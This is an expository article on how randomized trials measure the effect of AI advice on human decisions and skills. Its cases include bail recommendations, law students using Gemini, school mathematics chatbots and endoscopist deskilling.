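Ben-Michael and colleagues studied real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

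The researchers randomized 1,891 first-arrest cases so that the judge received the recommendation in about half of them and decided without it in the rest. The same judge made the final decision in every case.

The researchers scored each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. A judge could err either by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well, or by releasing someone on a signature bond who then missed court or committed a crime. For people given cash bail, the researchers couldn't observe the outcome they needed to score the decision. Some of these people stayed in jail, and those who paid may have behaved differently than they would have on a signature bond.

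### Comparing totals that nobody can observe

Randomization makes it possible to compare the judge with and without the algorithm anyway. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond and behaved well | 600 | 610 |
| Released on a signature bond and offended | 150 | 130 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |

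The judge wrongly released 150 people when deciding alone and 130 with the recommendation. Nobody knows how many people got cash bail unnecessarily. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number, *S*, who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The judge demanded cash from *S* − 600 of them when deciding alone and from *S* − 610 with the recommendation. Whatever *S* is, the recommendation prevented 10 unnecessary demands for cash. Adding the 20 fewer wrongful releases gives 30 fewer errors, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

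The method requires that the recommendation affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If the judge told some people that an algorithm had rated them dangerous, and this made them behave differently, *S* would no longer be the same in both groups. A recommendation in one case must also not influence the judge's decisions in later cases, as it could if the judge learned something from it that applies to everyone.

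The algorithm alone is harder to assess, because it never decided a case. Where it agreed with the judge, both were right or both were wrong, so only their disagreements matter. Of the 943 people whose cases the judge decided alone, the algorithm would have been harsher on 195 and more lenient on 89.

We know the outcomes for the 195 because the judge released them on signature bonds. Suppose 150 of them behaved well and 45 offended. The algorithm would then have made 150 errors that the judge avoided and avoided 45 that the judge made, a net 105 more errors. Nobody knows how the other 89 would have behaved on signature bonds. If all of them would have behaved well, the algorithm would have made 89 fewer errors than the judge, and if all would have offended, 89 more. Overall, it would have made between 16 and 194 more errors than the judge, so in this example the algorithm is worse however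 the 89 would have behaved.

The judge's decisions with the recommendation can narrow this range. The judge overruled the algorithm's lenient advice less often when given the recommendation, in 70 of 948 cases. More of the people for whom the algorithm advised a signature bond therefore received one, and the researchers could see how they behaved. Because cases were assigned at random, this also provides information about similar people in the other group.

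### What the recommendations changed

The judge's decisions did move a little towards the algorithm's.

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the algorithm | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Algorithm was harsher | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Algorithm was more lenient | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. This held for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for both white and non-white people. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that the judge was good at knowing when to overrule the algorithm.

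The algorithm alone would have required cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher than that of the judge alone when the researchers measured errors by whether people committed a new violent crime. A version of Llama 3, a language model from 2024, did no better when given the same inputs and asked to decide, and it was also harsher than the judge.

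The algorithm recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and the gap was particularly large for non-white people. For them, the algorithm's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's, for both new crimes and new violent crimes. This happened even though race wasn't one of the algorithm's inputs. Some of the corresponding results for white people weren't significant, but showing that the algorithm's disadvantage differed by race would require directly comparing the gap between algorithm and judge across the two groups.

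Whether the judge or the algorithm is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. When the outcome measured was new violent crime, the evidence favoured the judge if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below these thresholds, the data didn't clearly favour either.

Ben-Michael and colleagues base these results on interim data covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, all from a single judge. Nearly 2,000 cases are enough to estimate fairly precisely how the recommendations affected that judge, but not how they would affect others. The researchers also count a demand for cash bail as correct even if the person would have committed a crime with or without it.

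### Verdicts, stated reasons and use of information

The bail trial scored decisions, the diagnostic trial mostly scored written reasons, and the X-ray experiment tracked changes in people's probability estimates to infer how they used information. These measures would show different things about someone who copied the AI.

The judge in Dane County disagreed with a quarter of the algorithm's recommendations, so the judge did not always copy it. But the court records only the decision, not whether the judge reconsidered a case after reading the recommendation or merely went along with it.

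A radiologist who copied the AI would give their own reading no weight, so *d* would be close to 0. The estimate was 0.88, so copying wasn't typical. But a radiologist who looked at the X-ray again and noticed something could produce the same numbers as one who moved their answer partway towards the AI's as a compromise.

The doctors' grid comes closest to recording why a person reached a conclusion, but the chatbot that advised the doctors could also have written their reasons. CheXpert gives only probabilities, so radiologists who filled in a similar grid after seeing its prediction would have to find the evidence for and against each condition themselves. If a radiologist raised their probability from 20 to 50 per cent and correctly pointed to a shadow they had previously missed, they couldn't have copied that observation from the AI.

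## Testing people after the AI is taken away

In an unassisted test, people do a task without AI after a period of working with it. Because they can't copy from the AI during the test, their results measure reasoning more directly than the quality of their assisted work does. In the full design, everyone first takes a test without AI. Researchers then randomly assign people to work with or without the AI for a while, and everyone takes another test without AI, either immediately or after a delay.

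Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the experiment can work without the first test, but the first test makes the comparison more precise. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of *r*, adjusting the second score for the first removes a share *r*² of the variance between people. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 49 per cent, so the experimenter needs only about half as many participants for the same precision.

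People also get better at a task by repeating it, as the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study seem to have done. Suppose the average score rises from 50 to 60 among reviewers who practised with an assistant, and from 50 to 58 among reviewers who practised alone. The assistant then accounts for 2 of the 10 points. The tests before and after practice should use different questions of equal difficulty, and half of each group should take them in the opposite order in case one is easier.

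### Memory, transfer and general skill

What a good score means depends on how closely the later task resembles the earlier one. If the experimenter closes the assistant and asks why Lemma 2 is false, the reviewer may answer correctly by remembering the assistant's counterexample.

To test transfer (using a method on a new case), the experimenter could show the reviewer another paper. One of its lemmas claims that when a sequence of functions approaches a limit at every point, the areas under their graphs approach the area under the limit function. This lemma is also false. Let the nth function equal n between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else. The area under each graph is 1, but the values approach 0 at every point, so the area under the limit function is 0. The reviewer can't recall this counterexample from Lemma 2, but can find it by the same method, which is to look for a property that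 disappears in the limit.

To test general skill, the experimenter could use papers from other branches of mathematics, with faults such as a missing case or a circular argument.

Memory is weak evidence of reasoning. To claim that people now reason better about a kind of problem, an experimenter needs to show at least transfer, and claiming that they have become better reviewers requires evidence of general skill. An hour with an assistant is unlikely to change general skill measurably.

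An essay-writing study from the MIT Media Lab tested whether people could quote from the essay they had just finished. According to GIPA's *The research synthesis* (2026), an unsigned summary of research on AI in education, 83 per cent of people who wrote with ChatGPT couldn't quote anything correctly, compared with 11 per cent of people who wrote with a search engine or unaided. This suggests that the ChatGPT users had paid little attention to the text, but people can forget their sentences and still understand the argument.

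### Law students with and without AI

University of Minnesota law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested transfer in a randomized trial with about 100 of their second- and third-year students, published in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. The students played junior lawyers working on an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account that quotes the paper at length, describes the four tasks.

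| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that synthesizes the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | With AI | Without AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | Without AI | Without AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's case, with the first memo to hand | 60 minutes | Without AI | Without AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | With AI | With AI |

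The AI was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The researchers told the AI group to upload the sources and ask for a synthesis, then read the sources themselves, check the output and ask follow-up questions.

The professors preregistered a prediction that the AI group would write better first memos and then do worse without the AI. They were right about the first memos. In the National Law Review, they report that AI raised performance on the synthesis by roughly 50 to 70 per cent and that students who used it finished significantly faster. But the AI group also did better on the second memo, which everyone wrote without it, by 24 per cent according to GIPA. Schwarcz told Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer".

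### Better notes or better reasoning

In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that AI had helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding then helped them apply it. As evidence, he cited an analysis in which the AI group no longer had an advantage on the second memo once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first.

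The analysis fits equally well if the AI group's advantage on the second memo came from better notes rather than better understanding. Students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second, so the AI group still had notes that an AI had helped to write. The mark for the first memo reflects both the quality of those notes and the student's understanding, so adjusting for it would remove the advantage whichever of the two had caused it. In the National Law Review, the researchers describe the benefit as better initial work "on which subsequent work builds", which could refer to the notes or the understanding.

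The closed-book questions favour the explanation based on notes, because students had to answer from memory and the two groups scored almost the same. GIPA gives their averages as 3.88 and 3.86 out of six. With about 50 students in each group, a test this short can't rule out a difference of about half a question in either direction. But an advantage as large as the one on the second memo would be nearly a whole question, which would probably have shown up. Percentages on different tests aren't strictly comparable, though, and multiple-choice questions may miss the kind of understanding that helps someone write a memo.

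The simplest way to decide between the explanations is to give every student the same notes for the second memo, perhaps written by a practising lawyer. If the AI group still did better, its members must have learned more. A more informative version gives each student another student's first memo, chosen at random from one of the two groups. The invented scores below show what each explanation predicts.

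| Explanation | Student's first task | Score with notes from the AI group | Score with notes from the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better notes | With AI | 62 | 50 |
| Better notes | Without AI | 62 | 50 |
| Better understanding | With AI | 62 | 62 |
| Better understanding | Without AI | 50 | 50 |

Real results might fall in between, and the design would then show how much the notes and the understanding each contributed.

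Tiredness may have contributed too, because the AI group may have started the second memo fresher. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), Schwarcz said the control group spent an average of 69 minutes on the first memo, and another commenter put the AI group's average at 61. The same commenter objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources without AI. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages, that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand, and that lawyers often work to tight deadlines. He agreed that some students would have done better with more time. The trial may therefore show that AI helps people prepare in a hurry, but it doesn't show how the groups would compare after a full day with the sources.

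### Strong memos that got worse

When every student revised the second memo with AI, the weaker memos improved and the strong ones often got worse. GIPA reports a gain of 1.91 points for the lowest scorer and a loss of 8.08 for the highest. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes accepted changes that made precise sentences ambiguous, though he calls this speculation. In one of his earlier experiments, AI tools had also helped strong performers, so he thinks the revision task and its time limit mattered.

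Part of the pattern might have appeared without AI, through regression to the mean. Even if someone graded the same memos again, the highest and lowest marks would tend to be less extreme the second time, like the radiologists' most extreme probabilities. Because both groups revised with AI, the trial can't show how large this effect was. The researchers could measure it by having some students revise without AI, or by having new graders mark the unrevised memos again.

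### School mathematics with a chatbot and a tutor

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss after AI use in a field experiment with high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics in three groups. One group had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

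Students with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the control group, but scored 17 per cent worse on the later test without AI, according to KQED. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more of the practice problems. These are relative differences, so a 17 per cent loss would turn a mark of 60 into about 50. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm on the later test, but that is still far short of a 127 per cent gain. Anyone who judged the two chatbots by the practice problems would therefore have greatly overestimated what both groups learned.

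The researchers conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". PsyPost reports that it sometimes gave flawed answers, which students copied onto their practice sheets without understanding the material. The researchers also found a significant mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how well they performed, which is a reason not to rely on surveys that ask people whether AI has improved their thinking.

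GPT Tutor's hints made students do more of the work than GPT Base did, but the teachers' input may also have made it more accurate. A third chatbot that had the same teacher input but gave full answers would show how much of GPT Base's harm came from giving students answers and how much came from errors in those answers.

The law students gained and the school students lost, but their situations were different. The school students could ask GPT Base to solve the kind of problem they would later have to solve alone. The law students used AI to work out a rule and then had to apply it themselves, with instructions to check the AI's work against the sources. They had also completed at least a year of legal training. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that a differently structured experiment might well have produced the loss that he and his colleagues had predicted.

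### Endoscopists before and after AI

Neither trial followed people through months of work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It studied doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and measured their adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

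In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that detects growths during colonoscopies. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without the AI, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

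| Examinations without AI | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 for the fall of 6 percentage points, so chance variation between examinations is unlikely to explain it. But the interval doesn't account for other changes at the centres in the same months. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each examination.

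The researchers could adjust for some differences between the groups, including age and sex. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so an influx of younger patients would have lowered the rate even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced, so neither explains the fall. The researchers couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, whereas a randomized trial spreads both recorded and unrecorded differences across the groups by chance.

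Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that the fall occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they said "points to a genuine change in behavior". That makes it unlikely that one careless doctor caused the fall, but a change that affected all the centres at once, such as a heavier workload, would have produced the same pattern.

Centres that didn't introduce AI would make a useful comparison. If their rate had fallen from 28 to 25 per cent over the same months, only about 3 of the 6 points could be due to AI. Better still, researchers could recruit more centres, randomly choose when each one starts using AI, and compare those that have started with those still waiting.

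Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on some patients and may have got used to waiting for it to highlight a growth. If so, their detection rate might recover after a week or two without it, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Whatever the cause, patients whose adenomas they missed were worse off. In a comment published with the study and quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London said the study provided the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

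### Choosing a delay and keeping people in the study

An immediate test may reward short-term memory and miss changes that take longer to appear. The law students completed all four tasks in about three hours, so their results can't show how years of using AI would affect a lawyer. Schwarcz considers that long-term risk larger than the one he tested.

A test given a month later is a better measure of what people have retained, but they may have practised, talked to one another or used other AI tools in the meantime. To measure both immediate and delayed performance, an experimenter can randomly assign participants to an immediate or a delayed test. Giving everyone both tests requires fewer participants, but the first test gives them practice for the second.

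Longer delays also give people more time to drop out. Suppose two groups of 100 people would each average 60 on the final test, with half of each group scoring 80 and half scoring 40. If 20 of the low scorers in one group don't come back, the rest of that group will average 65. The groups will then differ by five points even though the AI had no effect.

Experimenters can calculate how much the people who didn't return could change the result. Suppose 80 people return from each group of 100, and 48 of them pass the test in the AI group and 40 in the control group. The pass rates are 60 and 50 per cent, a lead of 10 points for the AI group. If everyone missing from the AI group would have failed and everyone missing from the control group would have passed, the AI group would be 12 points behind. In the opposite case it would be 28 points ahead. These extremes are unlikely, but they show that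 the observed lead is weak evidence when a fifth of the participants are missing. In the MIT essay study, only 18 of the 54 participants took part in an optional fourth session, in which people who had written with ChatGPT wrote without it.

As in the ICLR trial, researchers should make an intention-to-treat comparison, so that people who hardly used the AI still count.

### Learning as a way to improve joint work

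Most experiments on AI advice treat people's ability as fixed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this makes complementarity, where people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone, look harder to achieve than it is. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis, which found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which shows participants the correct answers as they go along.

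Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback. The numbers below are the pair's performance minus that of its better member, in standard deviations, so a positive value means complementarity. The last two rows cover only the experiments in which the AI explained its advice.

| Experiments | Number of results | Pair compared with its better member | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
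| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

They think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, because they can then learn which explanations to trust. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations.

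The evidence for this is limited. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four papers, and the interval for their effect includes zero. None of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people got feedback. Researchers can give feedback only on tasks with known answers, and people may work better with AI on such tasks even without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the meta-analysis's other study characteristics in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. They still describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

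Feedback could also improve joint accuracy without improving anyone's reasoning about the task. Someone who sees the right answer after each proof may learn to spot false lemmas, or may only learn that the assistant is usually wrong about division by zero. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case results, people learned to side with the AI when it performed better, provided they had informative signals. To separate this kind of learning about the AI from better reasoning about the task, an experimenter could randomly give half the participants feedback and then test everyone with and without the assistant. If the feedback group did better only with the assistant, its members had probably learned when to trust it.

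Many professionals never get this kind of feedback. A peer reviewer may not find out for years, if ever, whether a proof was sound, and a judge who demands cash bail can't observe what the person would have done without it. Berger and colleagues accept that late, noisy or missing feedback obstructs learning, so their proposal suits training radiologists on past cases better than it suits peer review at a conference.

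### Whether an unassisted test is fair

Testing people without AI may seem pointless if they will always have it, just as it would be pointless to judge accountants by their long division. On this view, students in the school trial lost marks for lacking a skill they would no longer need, and a hospital should care about the detection rate with AI switched on.

People do sometimes have to work without AI. Schwarcz mentions oral arguments, client meetings and discussions with senior colleagues. Their own ability matters even when AI is always available, because generative AI is fallible and its users have to check it, as Bastani and colleagues point out. Someone who can't do the task may not notice when the AI does it wrong. Schwarcz argues that AI is most useful to people who can judge its output, and he bans it for his first-year students so that they develop that ability first. He admits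 that he has no data showing they need to develop it before using AI.

The value of being able to check an AI's work depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an assistant judges 90 of 100 proofs correctly. A reviewer who accepts everything also gets 90 right. A more skilled reviewer who catches 7 of the 10 mistakes, and wrongly overrules the assistant on 1 of the other 90 proofs, gets 96. If a better assistant judges 98 proofs correctly and the skilled reviewer checks its work with the same success rates, the reviewer gets about 98.3 right on average, barely more than the 98 from accepting everything. So the reply is weaker for very reliable tools, unless each mistake does serious harm, as a missed cancer can.

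Checking an AI's output does not always require the skill that an unassisted test measures. Someone who has forgotten long division may still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too large. Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies might become worse at finding growths without it but remain good at dismissing its false alarms. But the AI can highlight only what the camera shows, so a doctor who examines the bowel less thoroughly will miss growths with or without it.

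An experimenter can directly test people's ability to check AI output by leaving the AI on and planting mistakes in what it produces. Participants would look for the mistakes once at the start, spend several months working with or without AI, and then repeat the test with new cases. If those who had worked with AI then caught fewer mistakes than the control group, they would have lost a skill they need even if they always have the tool.
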